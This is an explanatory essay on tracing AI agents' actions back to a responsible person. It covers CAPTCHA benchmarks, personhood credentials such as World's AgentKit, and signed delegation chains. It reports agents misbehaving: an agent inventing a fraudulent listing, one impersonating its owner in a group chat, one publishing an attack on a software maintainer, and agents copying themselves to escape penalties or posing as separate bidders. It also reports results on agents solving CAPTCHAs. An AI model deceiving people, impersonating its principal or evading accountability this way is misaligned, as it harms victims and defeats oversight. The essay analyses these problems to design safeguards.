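# Keeping a person accountable for what AI agents do after the signup check

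## What a signup check proves and what it leaves open

Most online services check a new user once, when the user opens an account. Some of these signup checks test only whether the user is human, while others establish who the user is. In either case, services have usually assumed, without saying so, that the person who passed will be the one using the account afterwards. AI agents weaken that assumption because they can work through a person's account for months. An agent is AI software that takes actions, such as buying, posting or writing code, with little or no step-by-step direction. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and its operator is the company or individual that runs the software. The principal and operator may be different parties.

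When an AI agent does harm, somebody should have to explain it, repair it or be punished for it. That requires a way to trace the action back to a person. Researchers, companies and standards bodies disagree about how to do this, and some doubt that safety should depend on it.

### One account from Monday to June

Suppose a woman opens an account at an online marketplace on Monday. She solves a picture puzzle, enters a code the marketplace texts her, photographs her driving licence and turns her head for the camera. On Tuesday she connects an agent to the account to sell her old furniture and answer buyers. In June the agent takes a stranger's money for a table that does not exist.

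Monday's signup check showed the marketplace that a human was probably at the keyboard, that she could read messages sent to a certain number, and that her face matched the photograph on a licence that looked genuine. By June, nobody has established that she still controls the account, that the software listing the table is the agent she connected on Tuesday, or that she knew about the listing. Monday's records would look the same whether she ordered the fraud, the agent made up the table while pursuing a sales target she set, an outsider hijacked the agent, or she sold the account in March.

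### Puzzles, checkboxes and scores

The picture puzzle is a CAPTCHA, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". It sets a task that is easy for people and hard for software. Google's version, reCAPTCHA, has gone through three forms, which Wei Liu of Google describes in *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3* (2018). The first required every user to read distorted text and type it into a box. The second also used background signals, and about half of users got through with a single click. The third scores visitors from 0.0 to 1.0 based on how they interact with the site, without interrupting them. The site's owner decides how to respond to a bad score, for example by blocking the visitor or asking for a second proof such as a phone code.

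Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attack, makes a rival product called Turnstile that also uses no puzzles. Turnstile runs small programs in the visitor's browser. Some make the computer do a demanding calculation, while others check the browser's features and quirks for signs of automation. Depending on the settings, the visitor sees a checkbox, a box that needs no click, or nothing.

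Passing any of these tests is evidence that a human was present at that moment, but not of who they were or whether they had passed before. One person can solve fifty CAPTCHAs in an afternoon and open fifty accounts.

Solving a puzzle at signup has become weak evidence even that the user is human. In May 2025, agents still did much worse than people. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 20 types of modern puzzle in a working browser, leaving out distorted text because simple programs could already read it. The best agent, running on OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40%, against 93.3% for people. Less than a year later, *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reported that leading models picked out the right animal every time and solved 80–90% of "Bingo" puzzles, in which the solver swaps two cells of a grid to complete a row. In June 2026, *HLL* (Song, Su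 and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and GPT-5.4 70%. Four of the eight models transcribed distorted text without failure.

Defenders can design harder puzzles. Liu and colleagues created 27 new kinds, many of which depend on motion, memory or precise dragging. Agents had single-digit success rates on these, while people solved nearly all of them. But Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) point out in *TuringSpace* that several of the new puzzles depend on animation or timed clicks. An agent that works from still screenshots never receives that information, so the gap may narrow once agents can process video.

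Ding and colleagues published 125 difficult but untimed puzzles in November 2026. The puzzles test spatial understanding, such as how to move a sofa round a corner or which objects stand behind another. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1% of them. The human score was 94.1%, though the humans were three of the paper's own authors. On one set of the puzzles, raising the model's reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased its score from 67.2% to 83.2%.

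Another result in the same paper makes inventing new puzzles look even less promising as a defense. A CAPTCHA needs a fresh puzzle for each visitor, so its makers need a program that generates puzzles with their answers, and the program's output can also be used to train models to solve them. Ding and colleagues trained a small open model on 55,000 worked solutions from their generator, and its success rate rose from 1.6% to 33.1%.

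Liu and colleagues call even a 50% success rate for machines a critical failure, because an agent needs only one success to get in. By that standard, *TuringSpace* is already too easy, even though its makers built it to be hard.

Checks on behaviour have lasted better than checks on answers. Song and colleagues reran eight of their ten kinds of puzzle with an added rule that the solver's clicks and drags had to fit a plausible way of reaching the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 23.8%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 45%. These results don't measure the pass rate against Google or Cloudflare, whose systems use many signals the experiment did not try to reproduce, but they suggest why the industry moved from puzzles to scores.

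Telling humans from machines is also less useful than it was because many websites want some machines to come in. In April 2026 Google made reCAPTCHA part of a broader product. According to *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026), the product classifies visitors as bots, humans or AI agents and lets a site write rules for each. When an agent's behaviour looks fraudulent, the site can demand a human by showing a QR code. Zhen counts AI shopping assistants among the customers worth welcoming. A shop that welcomes them gains little from learning that a visitor is software, because it needs to know whose software it is.

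### Phones, documents and distinct humans

A phone check proves that the applicant can read messages sent to a given number. Its value came from phone numbers being harder to get than email addresses. In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, an essay on how the web might cope with agents, Renée DiResta notes that virtual numbers, which need no phone line of their own, have since undermined that value.

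The licence and the turned head go further, because they attach a name. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this identity proofing. According to NIST's *Identity Proofing Overview*, the aim is to make sure that the identity an applicant claims is real and belongs to the applicant. The checker first establishes which single person the applicant claims to be (resolution), then whether the documents are genuine and accurate (validation), and finally whether the applicant is that person (verification). The turned head is part of verification. It is a liveness check, which tests whether a living person, rather than a photograph, is in front of the camera.

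Generative AI has made this kind of check easier to fool too. DiResta writes that it can produce photorealistic identity documents, and that video filters let a caller appear as someone else in real time. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) urged standards bodies to reconsider how far to trust a selfie with an ID when nothing else backs it up. Still, a document check that works identifies a human by name, and a service can also establish that the human is distinct by comparing each new name with its existing customers.

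Proof of personhood aims to show that an applicant is a distinct human without revealing their name. Its methods differ mainly in how they establish uniqueness. World, the best-known private scheme, uses a device that photographs the applicant's iris, converts the image to a code, confirms that the code is new and issues a credential. BrightID uses the pattern of who vouches for whom. Other schemes hold gatherings in many places at the same time, since nobody can attend two of them. An issuer, the body that checks people and gives out credentials, can also start from a passport and leave the name off the credential, which is one way to make the personhood credentials that the next section covers.

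All of these depend on the issuer doing its job. According to DiResta, the founder of one scheme, Humanity Protocol, admitted in leaked audio from 2025 that it had issued roughly nine million "Human IDs" but verified only about one million of the holders as human.

Nearly all such schemes and most proposals for agents use two cryptographic tools. The first, a digital signature, uses a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may hold. The signer computes a short string from the private key and a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the string fits that exact message. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed the message, but not who signed it.

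A zero-knowledge proof lets a person prove a claim to a verifier, the party checking it, without revealing the facts behind it. For example, a woman can prove that she is a student without giving her name or university.

### Four questions about the June fraud

The stranger who paid for the table will want to know who did it. That question has several parts that are easy to confuse.

Authentication concerns who is asking. NIST defines it as proving "possession and control" of authenticators bound to an account, such as a password, a phone or a security key. The account holder can give these to someone or something else. To connect her agent on Tuesday, the woman had to give it a way to get in, perhaps her password or a token (a string of characters that the marketplace accepts in place of a password). When the agent presented it in June, authentication worked as intended and the marketplace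 let the agent in.

Authorization concerns what the asker may do. The marketplace allows the account to list goods, and the woman allowed the agent to sell her furniture. That permission presumably didn't cover a table she never owned, but this depends on what she told the agent, and the marketplace never saw those instructions.

Attribution means establishing which person or organisation stands behind an action. Monday's document check gives the marketplace a name to start from, which a CAPTCHA alone would not have done. But the name is tied to the account, and the stranger's complaint is about a listing. Before attributing the listing to the named person, somebody has to rule out a hijacker, a buyer of the account and a fault in the operator's software.

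The stranger wants accountability, which means that someone has to explain what happened, repair the harm or be punished. Accountability can fail even after attribution has succeeded, if the woman has no money or lives beyond the reach of the courts, or if a judge decides that the operator should pay. Part of it can also be achieved without attribution, because the marketplace might refund the stranger and never find out who was behind the sale of the table.

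### One person as many, and an agent for nobody in particular

DiResta describes two kinds of failure that agents cause on the human web. One builds on what security researchers have long called a "Sybil attack", which uses many false identities to manipulate a system that takes them for separate people. DiResta calls what follows when one person can run a thousand convincing agents "Sybil collapse". Product reviews, petitions and public comments on proposed regulations all depend on participants being distinct, countable people, and they stop meaning much when that is false.

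She calls the other failure "attribution collapse", which makes it unclear who is responsible because outsiders cannot tell in which of three ways an agent is acting. It may act as a person, which is impersonation; for a person, as a tool with delegated authority; or instead of a person, replacing their judgment with its own, perhaps without anyone noticing. DiResta also co-wrote *Personhood credentials*, so she already has a remedy in mind, but the distinction is useful whether or not one likes that remedy.

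A signup check is well suited to the Sybil problem, in which an attacker needs many accounts, because every account has to go through signup. If a marketplace admits each person only once, that limit holds no matter who or what later uses the account. A member may run a thousand agents, but they share one account, one vote in any poll of members and one daily limit on listings. Checks for a distinct human enforce this limit better than puzzles, which only raise the price of each extra account, at least until people start selling accounts that have passed the check.

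A signup check cannot settle attribution. The agent was not yet connected to the account on Monday, so no check that day, however strict, could have covered the relation between the two. That relation can also change afterwards. Within a single hour in June, the agent could use the same login to post a listing that the woman dictated, another that it wrote on its own initiative, and a third that a fraudster had planted in a message to it.

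DiResta describes a man in one of her group chats who had given an agent access to his WhatsApp account, where it replied to the group on his behalf. Both the account and the phone number behind it were his. The other members found out only because the writing did not sound like him and somebody asked, and the agent admitted to being a bot. They might not have found out if the agent had matched his style better or had been less candid.

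The owner was known in that case, but an agent's owner can be hard to identify. After an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains open-source software, Shambaugh wrote that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it in theory, but "in practice, finding out whose computer it's running on is impossible."

Many services check again after signup. Liu recommended putting reCAPTCHA's third version on several pages of a site, and Google's newer product follows a customer from registration through to payment. These later checks are good at detecting odd activity but weaker at identifying who is responsible for it, although Zhen lists "connecting agent and human identities" among the product's functions. Someone other than the woman who signed up could pass a QR code check that requires a human. A new face scan would confirm that she is the one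 present, and for a large payment that may well be worth the trouble. If the service required a scan at every step, she would end up doing the work she got the agent to do. Even then, the scans would show that she was there but not that she understood what the agent was about to sell.

There are four competing views on how to close the gap between a signup check and what an agent does months later. Supporters of personhood credentials think that giving each person one credential would solve most of the problem, because a service could then limit how much each person does and keep out those it has banned, without learning their names. Others want every action to carry a chain of signed permissions that leads from the agent back to a person. A third group wants an intermediary, such as the agent's operator or a payment company, to know who is behind the agent and disclose it only for good cause.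 The fourth group would build safeguards that work even when nobody can trace the person, such as holding a buyer's payment until the goods arrive.

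## The view that one credential per person is enough

A personhood credential proves that its holder is human and reveals nothing else, and an issuer gives each person only one. Adler and colleagues made the founding case for it in 2024. They think AI cannot pass for a person in the physical world or forge credentials secured by modern cryptography. An issuer can therefore require an offline step, such as attending an appointment or showing a passport that required one to obtain, and then issue a credential that software cannot fake. Because this check doesn't test ability, it should last longer than a CAPTCHA, which gets easier for AI to pass as models improve.

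The case also rests on what services might do without such credentials. In 2017, bots sent nearly 18 million comments to the US communications regulator about its repeal of net neutrality rules. A site facing that many posts from far more convincing agents could charge everyone a fee, which would be hardest on poorer users. It could also demand identity documents, which could lead to a record of everything a person does online, kept under their legal name. If the regulator had accepted one comment per credential, commenters could have stayed anonymous, and the bots would have needed a separate credential for each comment.

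Adler and colleagues recommend credentials alongside existing defences, without calling them enough, and expect that some uses of agents will need a fuller system of checks.

### How a service recognises someone it cannot name

Suppose the marketplace in the June fraud had asked for a personhood credential on Monday instead of a driving licence. The woman would have enrolled with an issuer beforehand. In one design that Adler and colleagues sketch, the issuer checks that she is a person who has not enrolled before, then adds a public key to a list of valid ones. Her phone holds the matching private key. The issuer doesn't have to record which key is hers. If it checks passports, for example, it can mark her passport number as used without linking the number to her key.

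When she signs up at the marketplace, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a private key matching some public key on the list. The marketplace learns that one of the issuer's credential holders is asking, but not which one. On its own, this would let her open a thousand accounts, because the marketplace could not tell her second proof from a stranger's first. So the phone also computes a pseudonym from her private key and the name of the service:

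*pseudonym = H(private key, service name)*

H is a one-way function. The same inputs always give the same output, but nobody can work backwards from the output to the key. Cryptographers call the output a nullifier, and the idea comes from digital cash, where it stops people spending the same coin twice. The proof can also cover this calculation, so she cannot make up a pseudonym.

If she returns to the marketplace for a second account, her phone produces the same string, and the marketplace sees that this credential already has an account. At a dating site, her phone produces an unrelated string because the service name is different. Even if the two companies compared their records with the issuer's help, they could not match the strings. They might still link her accounts in other ways, for example if she gave both companies the same email address.

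Adler and colleagues set two requirements for these credentials. First, an issuer must aim to give each person at most one credential, and must either make credentials expire or recheck holders from time to time, so that a stolen or sold credential does not work forever. Second, nobody must be able to use the credential to trace a holder's activity or link it across services, even if issuers and services collude.

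The limit applies to each issuer separately, so one person can hold credentials from several issuers. Adler and colleagues accept this because they think three identities per person do far less damage than a hundred. They want several issuers to exist because a single one would have great power over who can take part in online life, and anyone who objected to its methods would have to submit or stay out.

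### What the person behind an agent can lose

Adler and colleagues illustrate how credentials could discipline agents with an imagined marketplace called TradeHub, where people's assistants post listings and negotiate deals. To gain others' trust, an agent can prove that a credential holder backs it. If the agent causes harm and its principal fails to deal with it, TradeHub can suspend the principal without ever learning who they are. The principal then cannot vouch for any agent there for some time.

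The penalty has to fall on a person because software can too easily escape it by replacing itself, which a person cannot do. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that a punished agent could copy itself and get new credentials, much as the owners of an indebted company sometimes close it and open another.

A shared pseudonym can also expose agents that pretend to be strangers. A buyer at an auction might send five agents with very low offers, so that the seller loses faith in the asking price and accepts an offer from a sixth. If all six have to show a credential, the auction site can see that one person is behind them.

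In the June fraud, the marketplace would tell whoever holds the pseudonym to return the stranger's money or lose the right to trade. It wouldn't have to work out whether the woman ordered the fraud or the agent invented the table by itself, since either way she connected the agent and can repay the stranger. This is the scheme's most attractive feature, because it gives principals a reason to supervise their agents without anyone having to prove the principals' intent. The demand can also be unfair, since a woman would get the same one if an outsider had hijacked her agent.

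If she ignores the demand, the marketplace suspends her, and the stranger is still out of pocket. The suspension also has limited effect, mostly because of the features that protect her privacy. It applies only to that marketplace, so a rival would see a different pseudonym with a clean record. The issuer could not cancel her credential because it cannot tell which credential the pseudonym came from.

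She may also have ways back into the same marketplace. If it accepts credentials from three issuers, she could return with credentials from the other two. Adler and colleagues suggest that a site might allow each holder a few accounts that it cannot link to one another, in which case banning one would leave the others active. A ban also lasts only as long as the key behind the pseudonym. If someone loses a phone and the issuer replaces the credential with one built on a new key, the old ban no longer applies. The same could happen at each renewal if credentials expire quickly, which the paper recommends as a simple protection against theft.

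She still can't return indefinitely, because all this gives her only a handful of extra accounts, while a botnet (a network of automated accounts) has thousands. But a suspension deters only people who have something to lose at that service. A trader with ten years of good reviews will pay for the missing table to avoid being suspended, but the threat won't deter someone who opened the account for a single theft and always planned to abandon it.

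Adler and colleagues concede in a footnote that their proposed personhood credential (PHC) has a legal limit. Many theories of liability for agents depend on the victim being able to sue the principal, so the principal must be identifiable, "which a PHC alone does not achieve." A credential can therefore help exclude a person, but it can't help a victim get compensation through the courts unless somebody also knows whose it is.

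### Whether people would distrust agents without backing

TradeHub doesn't require anyone to vouch for an agent. Adler and colleagues think most honest principals would do so voluntarily, based on an argument from the economics of disclosure called "unraveling".

Suppose every seller in a used-car market can prove the condition of their car at no cost. The owner of the best car does so. Buyers then assume the remaining cars are worse on average and offer less for them, which gives the owner of the second-best car a reason to prove its condition too. This continues until only the owners of the worst cars offer no proof, and buyers can infer that a car without proof is a bad one. In the same way, honest principals would back their agents, and everyone else would learn to avoid agents that nobody backs.

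The argument works only if honest people have credentials or can easily get them. In a marketplace with 100 agents, ten of them fraudulent, if all 90 honest agents show a credential and no fraudulent one does, every agent without a credential is a fraud. But if only 20 of the honest agents have credentials, the group without them contains ten frauds and 70 honest agents whose principals never enrolled. That group's fraud rate is 12.5%, barely above the 10% a buyer would have assumed without checking credentials.

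It also needs the credential to be evidence of what buyers care about. A car inspection measures the car's condition, but a personhood credential shows only that a human exists, so fraudsters can get one too. Suppose five of the ten fraudsters use the credentials they are entitled to, while still only 20 honest principals have one. Then five of the 25 backed agents are frauds (20%), compared with five of the 75 unbacked ones (just under 7%). A buyer who trusted the credential would do worse than one who avoided it.

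A supporter could reply that those numbers apply to the first day. Each backed fraudster who gets caught loses the right to back agents, so the share of fraudsters should fall in the backed group but not in the unbacked group. The logic seems right to me, but it makes unraveling depend on suspension, and therefore on how fast the service catches fraud and how well it keeps suspended people from returning.

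Some innocent people will also stay silent, perhaps because they distrust the issuer or fear that their government could control it. Adler and colleagues themselves warn, in discussing free expression, that readers might discount what unverified people write or even label it disinformation. The same unraveling mechanism would then cast suspicion on people who have done nothing wrong, even when it works as intended.

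### 10,000 accounts and one bad agent

The case for credentials is much stronger where the harm requires many accounts, as with a fake petition that an agent could produce in an afternoon if no credentials were needed. If a service allows three accounts per credential, an attacker who wants 10,000 accounts needs 3,334 credentials. Software can't generate these, so the attacker has to get them from people by persuasion, purchase or theft. If the service accepts three issuers and each person holds a credential from all three, the attacker needs 1,112 people, which is still a lot to recruit.

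Adler and colleagues add that limiting each person to one credential should raise the black-market price, because people give up more by selling a credential they can't replace. They expect "authentication farms" to appear where a service lets people use a credential without limit. Workers at these farms would verify accounts all day and pass them to AI systems.

Limiting each person to one credential does almost nothing to stop a single harmful agent. The June fraud needed only one account, and so one credential, which the woman would have obtained honestly. Adler and colleagues discuss someone who verifies on a dating site and then hands the profile to an agent to run a romance scam. They answer that one profile will catch fewer victims than many would. Similarly, someone with one account can post falsehoods but can't use a crowd of fake accounts to repeat them.

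Limiting each person to one credential works against harms that require many accounts. It works less well against scams, because an agent can hold hundreds of conversations from one profile unless the site also caps messages per person. It doesn't stop an agent from publishing an attack on a named individual or leaking an employer's files, because one account is enough for either.

A rule against handing over an account is also hard to enforce. If a dating site forbids members to let an agent talk for them, a member can still verify in person and connect the agent afterwards. Adler and colleagues say the site would then need to look for signs of automation, such as activity at all hours. The site would then be scoring behaviour again, which the credential was supposed to make less necessary.

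### World and its tools for agents

World runs the main deployment of these ideas. It enrols people in person by scanning their irises with a device called the Orb. The scan produces an encrypted code, which people access through World's phone app, according to the payments news site The Paypers. Snow (2026) notes in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* that World attracted members partly by offering cryptocurrency to people who agreed to a scan. In March 2026, World released AgentKit, which lets users extend their proof of personhood to an agent.

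Exa's *World AgentKit*, a guide for developers who use Exa's web search service, sets out the steps:

1. The holder verifies in World's app and registers the agent's wallet, a pair of cryptographic keys that can also hold digital money. This happens once. It creates an entry in AgentBook, a registry on World's blockchain that links the wallet to an anonymous ID for the human.
2. The agent asks Exa for a search. Exa replies with a request for payment and a challenge, which is a short text containing a value for that occasion.
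3. The agent signs the challenge with the wallet's private key and sends it back.
4. Exa checks the signature, looks up the human's ID in AgentBook and counts how many free requests that human has used this month.

Each person gets 100 free search requests and 100 free page-content requests a month, however many agents they run. Making 10,000 free searches in a month would therefore take 100 verified people. This caps scale in the way the 2024 paper proposed.

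AgentKit extends x402, a standard that lets agents pay for services automatically. In DL Research's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, Dominik Clemente, a research engineer at the World Foundation, argues that payment slows spammers down but cannot show that two buyers are different people. Agents with enough money could still buy every ticket to a concert.

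AgentKit does less to discipline an agent once it starts working. Browserbase, which rents out web browsers for agents to use, checks the proof only when a session begins, and the session counts as verified until it ends. The websites the agent visits see a verified Browserbase browser but not the wallet or the World ID. If the agent cheats a shop during that session, the shop has no pseudonym to suspend and would have to complain to Browserbase.

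Neither company treats an agent without backing as suspect, although the unraveling argument predicts general distrust of such agents. At Exa, an unbacked agent pays for its searches without a discount, and at Browserbase it gets a standard browser instead of a better one.

AgentBook also seems to fall short of the privacy that Adler and colleagues asked for. Exa and Browserbase consult the same registry, so an agent that uses one wallet at both presents the same identifier to each. Changing wallets might not help, because Exa can recognise when two wallets were registered by the same person. In the 2024 design, the two companies would have seen unrelated pseudonyms. However, services that can recognise the same person could also share a list of people they have banned. Without additional mechanisms, a scheme cannot let bans follow people between services and also prevent those services from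 linking a person's activity.

In April 2026, World announced a new version of World ID with recovery for lost keys and an account that persists across apps, which should help keep a suspension in force when someone changes phones. It also announced a tool, made with the software company Vercel, that lets developers pause an agent until a human completes verification and then records the verification. Okta, which sells login systems to businesses, was planning a product called Human Principal to check whether a human is behind an agent. In June, Unchained reported that holders could link their World ID to widely used agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

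A similar project, *Self Protocol's Self Agent ID*, is a registry that links agents to proof that a human is behind them. In its sample code, a service sets a "sybilLimit" of three, presumably the most agents it will accept from one person.

The argument depends on how many people hold these credentials, and the figures come largely from the companies themselves. World, then called Worldcoin, announced 6 million signups in July 2024. In World's April 2026 announcement, an executive says that people have used World ID more than 450 million times, but this is a count of uses, not people. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported that World had struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up. World is also banned or facing regulators in several countries, according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication,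 but some aren't buying it*. Biometric Update also reported that after layoffs in June 2026, Tools for Humanity, the company that builds World's technology, said it would concentrate on five countries and build density in a few cities first. In most places, then, an agent without a World ID probably belongs to an honest person who has never seen an Orb.

### From any human to the same human

World has moved towards a stronger check. World Foundation's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a comment to US financial regulators in August, separates three things a company might want to know about a customer. Human presence is whether a live person is taking part now. Human continuity is whether this is the same person who took part in an earlier event, such as enrolment. Legal identity is who that person is. The foundation acknowledges that control of a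 credential does not necessarily show that the person using it is the one the issuer verified, and lists sharing, account takeover and substitution among the risks.

World's October 2026 offering for financial firms is largely about checking that a user is still the person who enrolled. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes a combination of liveness checks, cryptographic credentials and agent verification. According to *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026), the companies adopting World's technology include the investment firms Bain Capital and VanEck and the video-call company Zoom. An employee enrols at an Orb, which the financial firms will keep in their offices. Later, the employee's phone camera takes a new image and an app compares it with the encrypted Orb record. On a Zoom call, a blue badge then shows the others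 that the participant is human and who they claim to be.

World says that its cryptography keeps it from reading these records and that outsiders can audit the system. Even so, the badge serves a different purpose from the credential in the 2024 paper, which was meant to show only that its holder was a person. Colleagues on a call about a large transfer want to know that the face on the screen belongs to the finance director, and proof that it belongs to some human would do little to reassure them.

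Firms can choose when to demand the check, and a check on the finance director during a call does not cover what her agent does that night. The World Foundation told the regulators that presence and continuity checks "may supplement, but do not replace, identity verification".

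## The view that every action should carry a signed chain back to a person

Supporters of a second view want every request from an agent to carry a delegation chain, a series of signed grants by which a person passes authority to an agent, which may pass some of it on to other agents. The service that receives the request can follow the signatures back to the person and read what each agent was allowed to do. Identity checks don't provide this record. A face scan can show that the finance director is on a call, and a personhood credential can show that some human is behind an account, but neither shows what that person later allowed an agent to do.

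### Trails that end at a key

Most trails today stop short of a person. Zagarella (2026) writes in *Verified Human Root Attestation for Agent Delegation Chains and Audit Records* that attribution "terminates at a credential", such as a cryptographic key or an account with a login provider. In the June fraud, the trail would end at the woman's token. A credential doesn't reliably identify the person who used it, because people share keys, thieves steal them and administrators reset accounts. Zagarella focuses on settings such as government and regulated industries, where someone may have to prove years later which person authorised an action. The proof has to convince people who were not present and have no standing right to see personal data.

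The usual ways of connecting an agent make the problem worse. Many services rely on OAuth, the standard that lets one service act inside another without the user's password. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, OAuth assumes that a human is there to consent and that authority passes only once, from one application to one service. Developers who use it unchanged for agents tend to either let the agent reuse the user's token, so the service cannot tell the agent from the user, or give the agent a long-lived key with broad access, which does not show what task the agent was working on.

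Many of these tokens are also "bearer" tokens. Flanagan (2026) compares them to cash in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, because anyone who gets hold of one can often use it.

*The Human Root of Trust* (2026), an anonymous paper, presents the opposing principle as a moral claim: "Every agent must trace to a human." It asks for proof that the principal is a unique human, proof that a trusted device is in use, and a signed receipt for each action, issued after software has checked the action against what the human allowed. The paper calls itself a starting point, and it doesn't specify messages that a shop or a bank could start checking.

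### Maria's rail tickets

Suppose Maria wants her agent to buy rail tickets for a trip to Frankfurt. On Monday she passes a liveness check and lets the agent spend up to 200 euros until Friday. The agent gives 80 euros of this to a sub-agent, an agent that another agent starts or hires to do part of a task. On Wednesday the sub-agent finds a ticket for 74 euros, and the railway has to decide whether to sell it.

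In this version of the scheme, the railway receives four signed documents. The first follows Zagarella's draft. The other three work as in a capability system, where a signed certificate itself gives the named party permission to do something. Each document after the first contains a hash, a short string computed from the contents of the document before it. Changing even one character of that earlier document would change its hash.

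| Document | Who signs it | What it contains | How it refers to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The company that vouches for the liveness check | A reference to Maria's identity record, the time and kind of check, and a one-time number for this chain | It is the first document |
| First grant | Maria, with a key on her phone | The agent's public key; rail tickets only; 200 euros in total; ends Friday; the agent may delegate | The one-time number and a hash of the attestation |
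| Second grant | The agent | The sub-agent's public key; rail tickets only; 80 euros in total; ends Thursday | A hash of the first grant |
| Purchase request | The sub-agent | One ticket to Frankfurt, 74 euros, with the time and an order number | A hash of the second grant |

The railway works backwards from the request:

1. It checks the sub-agent's signature on the request against the public key in the second grant. Somebody who had merely copied the documents would fail here, because they would lack the sub-agent's private key.
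2. It checks the agent's signature on the second grant against the public key in the first.
3. It checks Maria's signature on the first grant against the public key tied to her identity record.
4. It confirms that each hash matches the document before it.
5. It compares the purchase with both grants. The purchase is a rail ticket, 74 euros is within both limits, and Wednesday is before both deadlines.
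6. It checks the attestation. The signature and the one-time number have to be right, and the liveness check must have been recent enough when Maria made the grant. The railway also looks up whether anyone has revoked the attestation, which means cancelling it before it expires.

If all of this holds, the railway sells the ticket. It knows that the attestation company has identified the person behind the purchase, but it doesn't need to know her name. In Zagarella's design, the railway can't tell who Maria is from the reference to her identity record. Only authorised parties can link that reference to a legal identity, under rules set for each deployment.

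### Why a later grant can narrow authority but not widen it

A purchase has to satisfy every grant in the chain. If each grant is thought of as the set of purchases it permits, the sub-agent may make only those that fall in both sets. Each further grant repeats the operation:

*allowed after grant n = allowed after grant n − 1 ∩ purchases that grant n permits*

Adding a grant can only shrink the intersection or leave it unchanged. The sub-agent's limit is therefore 80 euros, the smaller of 200 and 80. If the agent had written 500 euros into the second grant, the railway would either apply Maria's limit of 200 or reject the chain, depending on the system's rules.

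If the sub-agent changed its limit from 80 to 200 euros, the agent's signature would no longer match the document. The sub-agent could instead discard the second grant and show the railway only the first, which has a limit of 200 euros. But that grant contains the agent's public key, and the sub-agent cannot sign with the agent's private key. A shortened chain is therefore useful only to a party that already held the wider authority.

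The agent could still give the sub-agent its private key. The sub-agent could then spend the full 200 euros, and the railway would see only the agent. *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026) accepts that nothing can stop an agent from sharing a credential. Capability systems therefore hold whoever shared it responsible for everything done with it, which at least gives the sharer a reason to be careful.

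Narrowing limits spending along a single chain but not the total across several. Suppose the agent gives 80 euros each to three sub-agents. Every chain passes the railway's checks, but together the sub-agents can spend 240 euros when Maria's budget is 200. Somebody has to keep a running total. The railway could do it if all three sub-agents bought from it, but it would not see a ticket bought from a competitor. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe one system that tracks budgets and past actions. It can guarantee the spending limit only if it approves requests one at a time, because it could otherwise approve the same money for two sub-agents that asked at the same moment.

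Zhou and Zhang also warn that permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next. The sub-agent is allowed to buy a ticket with Maria's money, but neither grant lets it send her passport number to a booking site that asks for it.

### How OAuth records one party acting for another

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an approved internet standard, already covers part of this. It defines how software can trade one token for another at an authorization server, the system that issues tokens and that the receiving service trusts. The standard distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the new token identifies only Maria, and the railway cannot tell that anyone else is using it. Under delegation, it identifies both Maria and the agent acting for her.

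To get a delegation token, the software sends the server a "subject token" for the person it acts for and an "actor token" for the party that will act. The server checks both and issues a new token with an "act" (actor) field. After two exchanges in Maria's case, the token's subject would be Maria and its "act" field would identify the sub-agent. That field would contain another "act" field identifying the agent as the earlier actor.

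This resembles the chain in the rail example, but the railway can rely on less of it. Jones and colleagues require a service to base its decision on the token's main contents and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as "informational only". If the railway had banned Maria's agent for past fraud, it could not refuse the sale just because the agent appears in the token as an earlier actor.

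Maria and the agent also don't have to sign their own steps, so the railway relies on the authorization server's account of what happened. If the server wrongly combined steps from two different tasks, its token would contain a delegation that never took place, and the server's signature would still be valid.

The "act" field also records only who each actor was, not how much authority passed at each step, as Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, a draft extension. The server can give the sub-agent a narrower token, but the railway could not tell from the list of actors that the agent had passed on authority over only 80 of the 200 euros.

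Revocation is also less certain, because an exchange happens once and doesn't tightly link the new token to the old one. If Maria cancels the agent's token on Wednesday morning, the sub-agent's token may keep working unless the people running the system have arranged for cancellations to spread. Short lifetimes reduce the damage, and in the standard's example the new token lasts one minute.

Several drafts from 2026 would tighten the standard. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard has no common rules for preserving and validating a path across several exchanges, and proposes six ways to do so. Flanagan reports that the group in charge of OAuth spent September 2026 reconsidering some of its old assumptions, though she cautions that discussing a proposal does not make it a standard.

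### Adding the user's own signature

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, keep OAuth and add a grant that the user signs. They build on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that lets people log in to one site with an account from another. Their design has three tokens:

- The user's ID token represents Maria. Her login provider signs it, as it does in an ordinary login today.
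- The agent's ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- The delegation token contains references to the other two, such as their hashes, along with what the agent may do, when the permission ends and where to check for revocation. Maria signs this one.

A service that trusts Maria's login provider can check all three. The main gain over token exchange is that the service has Maria's own signature on the terms instead of relying on a server's summary of them.

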